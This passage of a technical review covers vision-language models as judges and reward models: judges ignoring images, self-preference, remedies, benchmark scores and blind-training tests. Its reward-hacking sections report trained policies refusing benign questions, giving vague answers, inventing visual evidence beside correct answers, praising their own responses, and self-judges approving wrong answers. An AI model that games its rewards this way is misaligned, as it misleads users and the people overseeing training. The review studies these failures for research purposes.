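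The judges were more than 80% accurate when the altered response also contained bad reasoning. Their accuracy dropped by more than 10 points when the only error was visual, so part of their success came from faults they could find without looking at the image. A policy that reasons fluently from a misread figure, as in the chord problem, produces the kind of response they are worst at judging.

### Judges that prefer the more informative answer

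*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model judged two answers to a question about the name of a park. The photo showed a bench with no visible name. One answer was that the name couldn't be determined, and the other gave an invented name that was supposedly inscribed on the bench. The judge chose the invented name, but when asked the question directly, the same model correctly answered that the name was not visible.

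To measure this preference, Zou and colleagues used pairs of answers for which people had chosen the better one. GPT-4o, which was not shown the image, picked the more informative answer in each pair, meaning the one with more explanation, context or detail. When people had preferred the more informative answer, GPT-4o as a judge agreed with them 85.3% of the time. When they had preferred the less informative one, it agreed only 26.3% of the time, far worse than guessing. The informativeness bias is the gap between these two agreement rates. It was more than 50 percentage points for most models and about 41 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

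Informative answers tend to be longer, but a preference for length explains only part of the bias. When Zou and colleagues kept only pairs of similar length, GPT-4o's gap fell from 59.0 to 44.6 points.

Removing the image made little difference to overall accuracy. GPT-4o fell from 66.5% to 65.5% on the MLLM-as-a-Judge benchmark, and two of the six models did slightly better without the image. Zou and colleagues conclude that judges are nearly blind to images. The benchmark also has a weakness. People preferred the more informative answer in 68% of its pairs, so a judge that always chose that answer would beat GPT-4o without looking at the images. If people had preferred the more informative answer in only half the pairs, GPT-4o's accuracy would be about 56%.

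Zou and colleagues give examples of judges ignoring facts they can see, but they don't count how often this happens. Park and colleagues' direct questions are better evidence on this point.

### Planted errors

*Seeing Isn't Believing* (Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues, 2026) tested larger and newer judges. The part of its benchmark that covers text about images uses 600 prompts with images. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered the prompts and then inserted errors into its answers, such as calling a dalmatian a labrador. Human reviewers confirmed that each error should lower the score.

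The table shows the percentage of planted errors that each judge missed. For single responses, a miss means the error left the score unchanged. For pairs, it means the judge did not choose the original answer as the only winner. For comparisons with a reference, it means the altered answer got full marks.

| What the judge does | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
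| Scores one response | 32.3 | 44.1 | 41.6 | 40.6 |
| Scores one response on several criteria | 27.8 | 28.2 | 24.6 | 33.3 |
| Chooses between two responses | 13.1 | 15.7 | 22.8 | 14.3 |
| Chooses between two on several criteria | 11.6 | 15.7 | 14.5 | 13.7 |
| Scores one response against the original | 15.1 | 18.7 | 19.9 | 21.8 |

Judges did best when choosing between two responses, probably because the responses differed in only one way, so the judge could tell where to look. Two responses sampled from a policy usually differ in many ways, so a judge used during training gets less help from comparing them.

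Even the low miss rates overstate how well the judges recognise errors. The benchmark also includes harmless edits, such as paraphrases, which should not affect the score. When scoring single responses, GPT-5.4 changed its score for 56% of the real errors and 52% of the harmless edits, and Gemini for 68% and 57%. Many of the score changes after real errors may therefore have had another cause. When comparing two equally good responses, all four judges named a winner more than 80% of the time.

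The judges' written explanations help distinguish the two failures. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, checked whether the Gemini judge's explanations mentioned errors that its scores had ignored. Counting the mentioned errors as detected raised the detection rate only slightly, so the judge had usually not mentioned the errors it missed. This is compatible with Park and colleagues' finding that judges can often see such details when asked, since a judge may not check a detail it is able to see. More reasoning helped Khan and colleagues' judges score single responses about images, but usually made their choices between two responses worse.

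Gemini wrote all the answers, so its results also test self-judgement, and it did slightly better than the other judges when comparing responses. But it had inserted these errors on purpose, in details it could probably see. Tests with planted errors make self-judgement look safer than it is, because in training a model makes mistakes where its perception fails, and it is least likely to catch those mistakes.

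### Judges that favour their own captions

A model may score its own captions highly because it is biased, because the captions are good, or because it scores every caption generously. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (Koyama, Wada and colleagues, 2026) describes a test designed to rule out the last two explanations. Twelve VLMs each wrote a one-sentence caption for each of 4,500 images. Every model then scored all 54,000 captions twice, once with human-written captions as a reference and once without, for a total of about 1.3 million scores.

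Koyama and colleagues averaged each judge's scores for each writer. They rescaled the averages by judge, to remove differences in generosity, and then by writer, to remove differences in quality. The result is how many standard deviations a judge's opinion of a writer lies above or below the average opinion of all the judges. With twelve judges, it can't exceed about 3.3.

All twelve models rated their own captions above average, with and without references. Without references, the self-preference scores ranged from 0.86 for Molmo-7B to 3.03 for InternVL2.5-8B, with GPT-4o at 1.08 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 1.84. In one case, Gemini described pieces of wood as beehives and mentioned a beekeeper who wasn't there, then gave its caption a perfect score of 1.000, compared with its average of 0.761 for its own captions.

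Reference captions were not a dependable remedy. They lowered GPT-4o's self-preference score to 0.55 but raised Gemini's to 2.64.

These scores measure how unusual a model's rating of itself is, but not how many points the bias adds. Teja, Khan and colleagues (2026) measured the bias in points in *Composition, Not Conversation*. Eleven open VLMs used a reference answer to grade their own and one another's answers to questions about images. After adjusting for each model's ability and each judge's leniency, Teja and colleagues found that every model favoured itself, by 2.6 points on average and by 12.9 for the smallest model. Poor visual perception is unlikely to explain this, because the judges were given the right answer.

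Using another model as the judge avoids self-preference, but the judge may still favour related models. In Koyama and colleagues' data, LLaVA-1.5 gave unusually high scores to LLaVA-NeXT and LLaVA-OneVision, two later models that reuse parts of its training. Models built on Qwen also tended to favour one another.

Panels of judges reduced self-preference bias. Koyama and colleagues combined five models, with weights fitted to human ratings, and the panel's self-preference score was 0.15. The panel's correlation with human ratings was about the same as GPT-4o's on one dataset (56.4 vs. 56.1) and lower on another (59.0 vs. 61.5). In Teja and colleagues' test, the majority verdict of all eleven judges matched people's verdicts on 96.0% of 400 conversations, compared with 92.5% for the best single judge.

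Self-preference may matter less in training than in comparisons between models. If a model judging its own responses raises all their scores by the same amount, the increase cancels in GRPO and, when both responses come from the model, in DPO. But Koyama and colleagues suspect that models score their own text higher because they assign it a high probability. If so, the increase would be larger for more typical wording, and training would reinforce that wording whether or not it was true.

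### Getting a judge to use what it sees

Several remedies make the judge consult the image before it gives a verdict. MJ1's prompt has the judge describe the images, list the claims in each response, check them against its description, evaluate the responses and then score them. Kumar and colleagues tried this prompt on Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B without further training, using 500 pairs for each of two tasks. Accuracy rose from 62.4% to 66.2% at judging edited images and from 53.4% to 55.1% at judging answers to visual reasoning problems. The smaller gain amounts to only eight or nine more correct verdicts.

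The judge's accuracy fell close to chance when the images were swapped for ones from other examples or replaced with a grey square. This judge needed the images, unlike the judges in Zou and colleagues' test, though its tasks also made the answers harder to guess from text alone.

Zou and colleagues' remedy, called BIRCH, starts from the responses. The judge corrects each one against the image, merges the corrected versions into a single reference, and compares the original responses with it. The table gives GPT-4o's agreement with people on MLLM-as-a-Judge:

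| Method | All pairs | People preferred the more informative answer | People preferred the less informative answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary judging | 66.5% | 85.3% | 26.3% |
| Answering the question first | 65.1% | 80.7% | 31.8% |
| BIRCH | 75.8% | 90.1% | 45.3% |

When GPT-4o answered the question first, it became better at rejecting false details but also rejected true ones that its own answer had left out. Writing a general caption first didn't help either (65.8%). The judge therefore has to check the particular claims in the responses, not just look at the image before judging. Even with BIRCH, GPT-4o did worse than chance when the more informative answer was wrong.

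BIRCH improved GPT-4o by 9.3 points but LLaVA-1.5-13B by only 3.3. This difference would make sense if BIRCH helps a judge use the perception it already has, since a judge with poor perception will write a poor reference. BIRCH also roughly doubles the judging time.

*D&A* (2026) applies the same idea to judging robot tasks by separating the description of what happened from the assessment. This improved recent models' results on two benchmarks, except that Gemini 4 Argon did no better on one of them. *D&A* suggests that Gemini may have been trained on that benchmark's data.

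Park and colleagues trained judges to detect visual errors. Each training example has a correct response, a version with a false visual detail, and a version that also has bad reasoning. The judge ranks the three and receives a reward of 1 for the right order, 0 for the reverse order, and 1/3 or 2/3 for orders in between. They trained Flex-Judge with GRPO on about 3,000 such examples to produce Perception-Judge. On the test with altered visual details, anchoring errors fell from 14.1% to 7.6% and perception errors from 9.4% to 6.7%.

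The test errors resemble those in the training data, so the gain may be smaller on mistakes that models make on their own. In an experiment with 10,000 training examples, Flex-Judge's correlation with human scores on the broader MLLM-as-a-Judge benchmark rose from 0.404 to 0.454 with ordinary preference pairs, 0.458 with pairs based on altered details, and 0.476 with the three-way ranking. This suggests that the altered details were not the main reason for the improvement.

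Park and colleagues also report that Perception-Judge matches GPT-4o at scoring single responses, with an average correlation of 0.466 compared with 0.439. However, its results on the benchmark's 14 datasets average only about 0.35, while GPT-4o's average 0.439. The two published averages were probably calculated differently.

These remedies mainly help a judge use information it already has. For details its encoder loses, the judge needs an outside source, such as an annotation or a model with better perception.

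### Scores on multimodal reward benchmarks

Reward benchmarks test whether a judge prefers the same responses that people do. Multimodal RewardBench 2 (MMRB2) has 4,000 pairs in four equal parts. Three parts involve generated or edited images. The fourth, multimodal reasoning, is the most relevant to perception rewards because judges compare answers to visual problems. Kumar and colleagues published these accuracies in March 2026, and guessing would score 50%.

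| Judge | Average over all four parts | Multimodal reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| MJ1 | 77.0% | 76.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.3% | 79.5% |
| GPT-5 | 72.2% | 70.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.9% | 66.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 64.6% | 56.6% |
| GPT-4o | 59.7% | 51.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 59.3% | 54.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 50.9% | 47.5% |

Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which many of the training methods use as their policy, did no better than guessing, so its overall verdicts would make a very poor reward. Some methods avoid relying on them by asking the model narrower questions or comparing its answers with known ones.

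MJ1 shows that training can make a small model a much better judge. Its base model, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, scored 58.5%. Kumar and colleagues trained it on 70,000 examples, first to imitate written judgements and then with GRPO. They rewarded the judge for agreeing with the known preference and for reversing its verdict when they swapped the two responses. Before they added the reward for reversing, the model chose whichever response came first about twice as often as the other. Most of the gain probably came from training, since the prompt alone added only a few points.

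In April 2026, Zou and colleagues reported that GPT-4o scored 61.1% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 57.6% on VL-RewardBench, which focuses on cases that are difficult for VLMs. BIRCH raised these scores to 67.0% and 61.5%. The researchers had corrected some of the human labels, so these figures are not directly comparable with other published scores.

The newest results, from November 2026, are for robot tasks. With GPT-6 Astra as the judge, *D&A* scored 0.714 on RBM-EVAL-OOD, compared with 0.648 for Robometer, the best earlier method. On RoboRewardBenchmark, *D&A* had an average error of 0.63, the same as GPT-5.5 with long reasoning but without separate description and assessment. GPT-6 Astra is much newer than the models in the MMRB2 table, so the best current judges probably score higher on MMRB2 than the table shows.

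A model with a high benchmark score can still give a poor perception reward. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) built reward models from the internal vectors of a frozen Qwen3-VL. They trained a linear function to score a real caption above a copy with a false detail, such as a blue fence in place of a red one. In October 2026, the 32-billion-parameter version beat GPT-4o by 6.6 points on VL-RewardBench. On MMRB2 it scored 59.9%, below the 64.6% the same Qwen model reached when prompted for a verdict in words.

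The best vectors came from well below the model's final layer. For the 4-billion-parameter model, their accuracy was 5.8 points higher than the final layer's. Some visual information useful for judging may therefore be easier to read from the middle of the network than from its output. This would help explain why judges' verdicts don't reflect visual facts the models can detect.

Li and colleagues also trained two scoring functions, one on the half of the altered captions where CLIP could detect the change and the other on the half where it could not. The two had similar benchmark accuracy but differed by 6.4 points in how well they judged hallucinations.

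## Reward hacking under imperfect visual rewards

Benchmarks test a judge on a fixed set of responses, but in training the policy changes its responses to earn more reward, so it can learn to make the mistakes that the judge accepts. Researchers found some cases by accident, such as the extra boxes in VLM-R1. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) produced reward hacking on purpose. They trained Qwen3-VL models with 2 to 32 billion parameters on flawed rewards and used a 235-billion-parameter model from the same family to evaluate the results.

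Yao and colleagues found that hacking became much less common when the reward checked the answer, and slightly more common when it also checked visual evidence by matching keywords. On a different task, using a model to check the evidence reduced hacking. They conclude that whether a visual reward helps depends on how reliable the verifier is. This is plausible, but their experiments changed too many things at once to establish it.

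### Three rewards of increasing detail

Most of the experiments use questions about images that a model should either answer or refuse. A benign question calls for a helpful answer, and a risky one, such as a request for help with weapon-making instructions shown in the image, calls for a refusal. The models first learned from 2,439 example responses and then trained with GRPO on 649 questions, using one of three rewards:

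- **Outcome-only:** a program looks for phrases such as "I cannot" to decide whether the response is a refusal, and compares this with the question's risk label. It ignores the content of the answer.
- **Answer-checked:** the decision to refuse counts for less, and the response earns up to 3 points for using the same words as a reference answer.
- **Evidence-checked:** the response also earns points for mentioning things on a list of what the image shows, and loses points for words that appear in neither the list nor the reference answer.

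All three rewards also deduct 0.01 points per word, penalise repetition and add 0.1 points if the response has more than five words.

The outcome-only reward is +3 for refusing a risky question and −1.5 for refusing a benign one. For answering, it is −3 and +1.5, respectively. If the policy assigns probability p to a question being risky, the expected reward is 3p − 1.5(1 − p) for refusing and the negative of that for answering, so refusing has the higher expected reward whenever p is above 1/3. About 36% of the training questions are risky, so a policy that refused everything would get a higher average reward than one that answered everything.

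The reward also favours vague answers. On a benign question, a vague six-word answer scores 1.5 + 0.1 − 0.06 = 1.54, while a careful 80-word answer scores 0.80.

### Two ways to count hacking

The evaluator receives the image, the question, its risk label, a reference answer and the model's response. It labels the response as hacking if the response ignores the question, is generic, refuses needlessly, or is too cautious to be useful. The reward hacking rate (RHR) is the share of responses with this label.

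Some of these responses may have been just as bad before reinforcement learning. The newly rewarded failure rate (NRFR) therefore covers only the questions on which the training reward scores the new response above the earlier one:

$$\text{NRFR}=\Pr\big[\text{hacking}\mid r(y_{\text{new}})>r(y_{\text{earlier}})\big]$$

Suppose a model answers 100 questions:

| Change in reward | Responses | Hacking | Rate |
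|---|---|---|---|
| Higher than before | 40 | 20 | 50% (NRFR) |
| Same or lower | 60 | 10 | 17% |
| All | 100 | 30 | 30% (RHR) |

The 30 failures are concentrated in the first row, which suggests that the reward favoured them. If all of them were left over from before and unrelated to the reward, they should be about equally common in the first two rows.

However, NRFR doesn't account for whether the earlier response was also a hack. If the model used to refuse a benign question in 30 words and now refuses it in eight, its reward rises by 0.22 and the old failure counts as newly rewarded. If this happened in 8 of the 20 cases, training created only 12 new failures. To count new failures directly, the evaluator would have to label both responses.

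Yao and colleagues report that NRFR exceeded RHR for the 2B and 32B models with both the outcome-only and the answer-checked reward. This is evidence that the rewards favoured hacking, but it doesn't show how many failures training caused.

### Effects of the reward and of model size

The table shows RHR on 320 test questions with clear risk labels:

| Model | Outcome-only | Answer-checked | Evidence-checked, by keywords |
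|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 42.6% | 25.5% | 27.7% |
| 4B | 33.2% | 16.6% | 20.0% |
| 8B | 19.1% | 14.5% | 17.2% |
| 32B | 18.3% | 11.9% | 14.1% |

The answer-checked reward did best at every size. The answer check may not be the only reason, because this reward also more than halved the points that depended on whether the model refused.

Hacking fell as models grew, but 54.9% of the 32B model's responses still got worse after reinforcement learning with the outcome-only reward. The evaluator scored the responses from before and after training side by side, from 0 to 10, and the average fell by 0.64 points. With the answer-checked reward, the average rose by 0.22 points, though 26.4% of responses still got worse.

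The benefit of size is hard to measure without each model's hacking rate before reinforcement learning, because larger models may have started with fewer bad responses. The 2B model also used 4-bit precision during supervised fine-tuning, unlike the others.

Hacking became more common when Yao and colleagues added borderline questions to both training and testing. With the outcome-only reward, the 2B model's RHR rose from 42.6% to 48.1%. That reward gives 2 points for refusing a borderline question and 0.5 for answering it, while the reference responses answer such questions and add a safety note, so the reward and the evaluator conflict by design. RHR rose more with the keyword check of evidence, from 27.7% to 36.7%, although that reward's refusal score does not favour refusing borderline questions.

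### Why the algorithm ranking may not generalise

Yao and colleagues also compared GRPO with DAPO and RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out). RLOO subtracts the average reward of the other responses in the group from each response's reward, but usually doesn't divide by the standard deviation. They used an extreme reward that gave 5 points for one exact refusal sentence, 1 point for other responses containing "sorry" or "cannot", and −1 for everything else. It also penalized long responses.

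GRPO's hacking rate was 48–53% at all three model sizes tested, and RLOO's was 67–68%. DAPO's rate fell from 67.2% at 2B to 48.5% at 4B and 45.5% at 8B. Yao and colleagues recommend GRPO when a reward may be unreliable, because its normalisation dilutes extreme rewards.

The arithmetic supports this explanation for the reward they used. If one of eight responses earns 5 and the rest earn −1, the rewarded response gets an advantage of +6 with RLOO but only about +2.6 with GRPO. With an ordinary reward of 1 or 0, however, one rewarded response in eight gets about +2.6 with GRPO and only +1 with RLOO, so GRPO might learn a rare hack faster than RLOO. *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?* (2026) also links visual shortcuts in video models to the strength of the reward.

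The test also can't distinguish resistance to hacking from slow learning, because models could get a high reward only by refusing. At 2B, RLOO's reward rose fastest and GRPO's slowest. Comparing the algorithms on a reward that is also high for good answers would be more informative.

The explanation for DAPO's improvement with size is weaker. Yao and colleagues attribute it to separate clipping limits for raising and lowering a token's probability, but their published settings list only one limit, 0.2.

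### Keywords and a model as checkers of evidence

The keyword version of the evidence check adds two terms to the answer-checked reward:

$$R_{\text{evidence}}=R_{\text{answer}}+0.75\sqrt{\frac{m}{n}}-1.6\,u$$

Here n is the number of items on the image's evidence list, m is the number that the response mentions, and u is the share of the response's content words found in neither the list nor the reference answer. (The reward shrinks both terms for correct refusals.)

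The lists contain 19 items on average, so an answer that mentions five of them earns about 0.38 points. "The dog is behind the sofa" and "the sofa is behind the dog" earn the same reward, because the program doesn't check how the words relate. A true answer loses 0.48 points if 30% of its content words are on neither list. A false answer that uses listed words can therefore score higher than a true one that uses unlisted words.

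For questions about charts, Yao and colleagues replaced these two terms with a score from Qwen3-VL-235B, which receives the image as input. A response earns 1 point if its main claims are grounded in the image, 0.25 if they are partly grounded, and −1 if they are not. This lowered RHR from 10.0% to 8.5%, whereas the keyword check had raised it from 25.5% to 27.7% for the 2B model on safety questions. Yao and colleagues say they kept the intervention fixed and changed only the verifier, and they recommend a model judge or a gate like PEARL's.

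But the task, the reward terms and their weights also changed. The keyword version's trouble may have come from its penalty for unlisted words, which the model judge lacks. Keyword matching is not always harmful, since the answer-checked reward also uses it and had the lowest hacking rates on the safety questions.

The effects are also small. The rise of 2.2 points amounts to about seven of the 320 test questions and could be due to chance. The rate rose at all four sizes, which makes chance less likely, but the four comparisons share the same test questions.

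Another problem with the chart result is that Qwen3-VL-235B supplied part of the reward and then evaluated the outcome, so the policy may have learned what that model accepts instead of how to read charts. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) found a similar bias in image generation, where each automatic judge, compared with people, favoured the method that had used a scorer like itself. The study compared one image from a model trained by reinforcement learning with the best of 16 images from the untrained model, chosen by a VLM. People found the trained model 5.5 points better. A detector similar to the training reward found almost twice that difference, while a VLM judge similar to the one that chose the images found none.

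*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* isolated the effect of the judge in an experiment on text by changing only the judge and keeping the prompts, scoring criteria and training settings the same. Three models from different companies then checked the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as satisfied. On medical questions, the share that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% with the weaker judge but stayed between 15% and 21% with the stronger one. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the weaker judge about as much as the 7-billion-parameter policy did.

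This supports the view that verifier reliability matters, but a reliable verifier wasn't enough. Even with the stronger judge, evaluators that didn't use the scoring criteria preferred the untrained model's responses. Training had made responses more complete but less factually correct, because the criteria mostly rewarded including content. A checklist of visual facts that doesn't penalize false statements could have the same effect.

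### Fabricated evidence beside a right answer

The failure most relevant to perception is a correct answer supported by invented visual evidence. In an example from Yao and colleagues, a trained model answered a chart question correctly but made up what it claimed to read from the chart. The misreading of the bar chart as "April 40, May 60" has the same fault, and an answer check gives it full credit.

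*Checking the Checkers* (2026) points out that accepting such a response is a false positive if the reward is meant to encourage valid reasoning, but not if it is meant to encourage only right answers.

RHR measures this failure poorly. The evaluator's instructions for labelling a response as hacking mainly cover refusals and generic answers, and omit false statements about the image in an otherwise helpful response. Yao and colleagues don't report a separate rate for fabricated evidence, so the fall from 10.0% to 8.5% on charts doesn't show that fabrication became less common.

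*Journey Before Destination* (2025) uses a more suitable measure, the unfaithful perception rate. This is the share of sentences describing the image that Claude 4 Sonnet labels as unfaithful to it. If one of four such sentences is unfaithful, the response's rate is 25%, whether or not the final answer is right.

Two other studies suggest that fabrication should be measured separately. *Attend to Evidence* (2026) examined a Qwen3-VL-4B model trained only on final answers. The model's responses were more likely to contain hallucinations when its attention matched the relevant parts of the image less closely. This is only a correlation, but it shows that a model trained this way can still fail to use the right evidence.

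*Vero* used a text-only model, Qwen3-32B, to judge open-ended responses about images. The policy began to invent details that it couldn't determine from a screenshot, such as a "15px vertical gap" between two fields and exact colour codes. It also praised its own responses for being complete. The developers stopped the hacking by giving the judge stricter instructions, including a rule to give the lowest score to any response that evaluates itself. That rule targets the self-praise, but a judge without the image still can't check an invented measurement.

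### When the policy is its own judge

Yao and colleagues took their rewards from rules, stored references and a much larger model, and didn't test self-judged rewards. Their results still suggest that adding an unreliable visual check can backfire, and a policy checking its own claims may be unreliable when it misreads the image.

The training experiments in *CapRL++* (2026), an extended version of *CapRL*, are more direct evidence. When Qwen2.5-VL-3B itself judged the captions, it favoured long ones, and the policy learned to write long passages only weakly grounded in the image. To measure caption quality, a text-only model answered questions from the captions:

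| Reward for captions | Average over 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| No training | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B as judge | 42.5 |
| A separate 3B reward model as judge | 38.4 |
| Right answers to questions about the image, given only the caption | 48.3 |

Training the policy on its own judgments of its captions improved them, though much less than the reward based on known answers. The separate reward model did worse than the self-judge because it gave short captions higher scores, and the policy eventually wrote only ":description". Replacing the self-judge with an external one therefore does not always reduce reward hacking.

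Experiments on text show how a self-judge can become less reliable during training. *Checking the Checkers* describes a verifier by its false-positive rate ρ⁺, the share of wrong responses it accepts, and its false-negative rate ρ⁻, the share of right responses it rejects. In GRPO, these errors scale the training signal by

$$J=1-\rho^+-\rho^-$$

A verifier that accepts 30% of wrong responses and rejects 20% of right ones has a J (true-positive rate minus false-positive rate) of 0.5, so its signal is half as strong as a perfect verifier's but still rewards right responses more often than wrong ones. This assumes the error rates stay the same, but a policy can raise the false-positive rate by learning to write wrong responses that the verifier accepts.

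*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) measured this change. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model judged its own answers to school mathematics problems, and DPO trained it to prefer the answers it accepted. The answer format discouraged reasoning, which kept accuracy low. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed near 20%. In one run, J fell from 0.31 to 0.06, so the judge could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. The gap between approval and accuracy was only about 9 points when the model could reason step by step and started at 84% accuracy, which left fewer mistakes to exploit.

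Zhou cut the share of wrong answers that a judge accepted from 71.9% to 1.2% by making the judge commit to its own answer before using the one it was judging. This may work less well for perception, because a judge whose image encoder merges two overlapping birds into one will probably repeat the miscount in its own answer.

A few known answers may also help prevent reward hacking. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model's reward for its own evaluations kept rising late in training while its accuracy collapsed. Giving the evaluator answers to 1% of the prompts prevented the collapse.

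## Training with the images removed

Training on images can raise a model's benchmark score without improving its perception. Blind training tests how much of the gain came from the images. Researchers train one copy of a model normally and another on the same questions with the images removed or replaced by blanks, then test both copies with real images. The share of the normal gain that needed no images during training is

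$$\text{share}=\frac{\text{accuracy after blind training}-\text{accuracy before}}{\text{accuracy after normal training}-\text{accuracy before}}$$

A share near 1 means the training images contributed little. In experiments with common training data, the share has often been above one half, but it can fall to about zero when the questions require the image.

### Preference training that ignores the image

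Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of this kind in *MDPO*. They used DPO to train Bunny-v1.0-3B, a small open VLM, on 10,000 preference pairs, then repeated the training with every image removed. On MMHalBench, a hallucination test, the model trained without images did as well as the one trained with them, or slightly better. DPO's loss allows this because the preferred response often differs from the rejected one in ways that a model can learn from the text alone.

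Their method, mDPO, adds a loss in which only the image differs:

$$L_{\text{image}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\Lambda(m_w)-\Lambda(m_l)]\big),\qquad \Lambda(m)=\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid q,m)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid q,m)$$

Λ(m) measures how much more likely training has made the preferred response y<sub>w</sub> to question q when the model sees image m. The original image is m<sub>w</sub>, and m<sub>l</sub> is a random crop of less than 20% of it. Suppose the response is "a dog lies on a red sofa" and β is 0.1. If training doubles the response's probability with both the full photo and the crop, the two Λ terms cancel and the loss stays at 0.693. If training doubles it with the full photo but halves it with the crop, the loss falls to 0.626. A general preference for certain wording therefore can't lower this loss, and without images the loss would provide no training signal.

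The model could still lower the loss by making the response less likely with both images, as long as its probability fell more with the cropped one. To prevent this, mDPO adds a third loss, the anchor, which encourages the model to raise the probability of the preferred response above its starting value.

| Model and training | MMHalBench score, out of 6 | Descriptions with an invented object (Object HalBench) | Objects covered (AMBER) |
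|---|---|---|---|
| Bunny 3B, before | 2.11 | 43.0% | 75.6% |
| Bunny 3B, DPO | 2.28 | 44.3% | 74.1% |
| Bunny 3B, mDPO | 2.96 | 27.0% | 67.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, before | 2.19 | 54.7% | 51.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, DPO | 2.14 | 49.0% | 55.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, mDPO | 2.39 | 35.7% | 52.4% |

Most of Bunny's gain depended on the image loss. Without the image loss, 40.3% of descriptions contained an invented object, compared with 34.3% without the anchor. Bunny improved most on questions with a false premise about the image, scoring 4.17 with mDPO, up from 1.50 with DPO. But its coverage fell by 8 points from its starting level, so it may have hallucinated less partly by saying less. LLaVA's improvement is more convincing because its coverage held steady.

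The choice of the second image matters too. When Wang and colleagues used an unrelated photo instead of a crop, 40.7% of Bunny's descriptions contained an invented object. An unrelated photo is so easy to tell apart from the original that the model learns little from the contrast.

### Image-DPO and the objection to image pairs

*Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs* (Luo, Cao and colleagues, 2025) introduces a similar method, Image-DPO, which blurs, pixelates or edits the image to make the worse version. The loss as printed compares probability ratios, whereas mDPO's loss compares their logarithms.

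Luo and colleagues tested Image-DPO on questions whose text suggests one answer while the image shows another, such as a soccer ball shaped like a torus. On 600 such questions, people scored 98.3% and GPT-4o scored 66.2%. LLaVA-1.5-7B improved from 29.7% to 34.2% with Image-DPO, and to 31.3% with ordinary DPO on responses from the same data pipeline. They also ran ordinary DPO on corrupted images to check whether exposure to such images explained the difference. That model scored 31.0%, so the contrast between images seems to help, although the advantage is only about 19 questions.

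Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization* that these losses don't follow from DPO's derivation. In DPO, the term β log Z(m, x) cancels only because both responses have the same image m and prompt x. When the images differ, β log Z(m<sub>w</sub>, x) − β log Z(m<sub>l</sub>, x) remains, but mDPO leaves it out.

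SymMPO instead pairs each image with a similar one and obtains a correct response for each. It trains the model to prefer each image's own response over the other image's response. Each comparison keeps the image fixed, so the extra term cancels.

In a matched comparison on LLaVA-1.5-7B, accuracy on AMBER's yes/no questions was 71.3% with DPO, 80.6% with mDPO and 82.6% with SymMPO, so the missing term reduced mDPO's gain on this test only slightly, if at all. On Object HalBench, however, DPO did best, with invented objects in 12.9% of responses, compared with 19.9% for mDPO and 19.5% for SymMPO. This reverses Wang and colleagues' result. Liu and colleagues blame the captions used to build their preference data, which often miss fine detail, but this doesn't explain why DPO did better with the same data.

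*Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies* (2026) tested the mismatch more directly by adding it to a method that otherwise avoids it. Performance fell, and fell further when the comparison swapped the images than when it changed only the part of the prompt that specifies which image to describe.

### Blind gains in reinforcement learning

Ye and colleagues ran similar tests with GRPO. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B for 100 steps on Geometry3K under four conditions, with three runs of each. The model saw the real figure, a caption of it, no image, or a uniform grey canvas. Before training, it answered 17.5% of the test questions correctly with the real figures and 9.0% with grey canvases.

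| Trained with | Gain with real test images, in points | Share of the normal gain | Gain with grey test images, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real images | 23.8 | – | 1.9 |
| Captions | 17.1 | 72% | 2.4 |
| No images | 13.7 | 57% | 1.5 |
| Grey canvases | 12.5 | 52% | 1.4 |

For the 7B model, training on grey canvases recovered 78% of the normal gain (95% interval: 64% to 92%). Better formatting does not explain the 3B model's result, because training on grey canvases still recovered 51% of the gain on the 497 of 601 questions where the untrained model already gave an answer that the program could extract.

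The blind-trained models improved by 12.5 points with real test images but by only 1.4 with grey ones (last column), so they still used the figures and had not simply learned to guess. They had probably become better at reasoning from the visual information they could already extract.

The results by type of task fit this. On plots that marked the target's location, so the model only had to read its value, the 3B model's pair accuracy rose 14.3 points after normal training and 13.8 after blind training. On coordinate plots where the question only named a point, so the model had to find it, pair accuracy rose 1.8 points after normal training and fell 2.8 after blind training. The 7B model did learn a little about finding named points from the real figures, gaining 3.5 points.

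### A second study, in physics

Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SeePhys Pro*, found blind gains in physics. Their benchmark has four versions of each of its 1,000 problems. The first is text only, and the second moves the structure of the system, such as the layout of a circuit, into a diagram. The third also moves the labels and values into the diagram, and the fourth puts the whole problem into one image with handwritten text. Across 15 models, average accuracy fell from 49.2% on the first version to 35.8% on the last, and the largest drop came when the values moved into the diagram.

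They trained Qwen3-VL-4B on about 8,000 other physics problems that GPT-5-mini had judged to need their images:

| Training | Text only | Everything in the image | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.9% | 6.4% | 3.5 |
| Real images | 18.3% | 10.8% | 7.5 |
| Black images | 20.9% | 13.0% | 7.9 |

The gap between text accuracy and image accuracy widened after training, whereas better perception should have narrowed it. The gap grew partly because overall accuracy roughly doubled, but the ratio of image accuracy to text accuracy also fell slightly, from 65% before training to 59% after training with real images and 62% after training with black ones.

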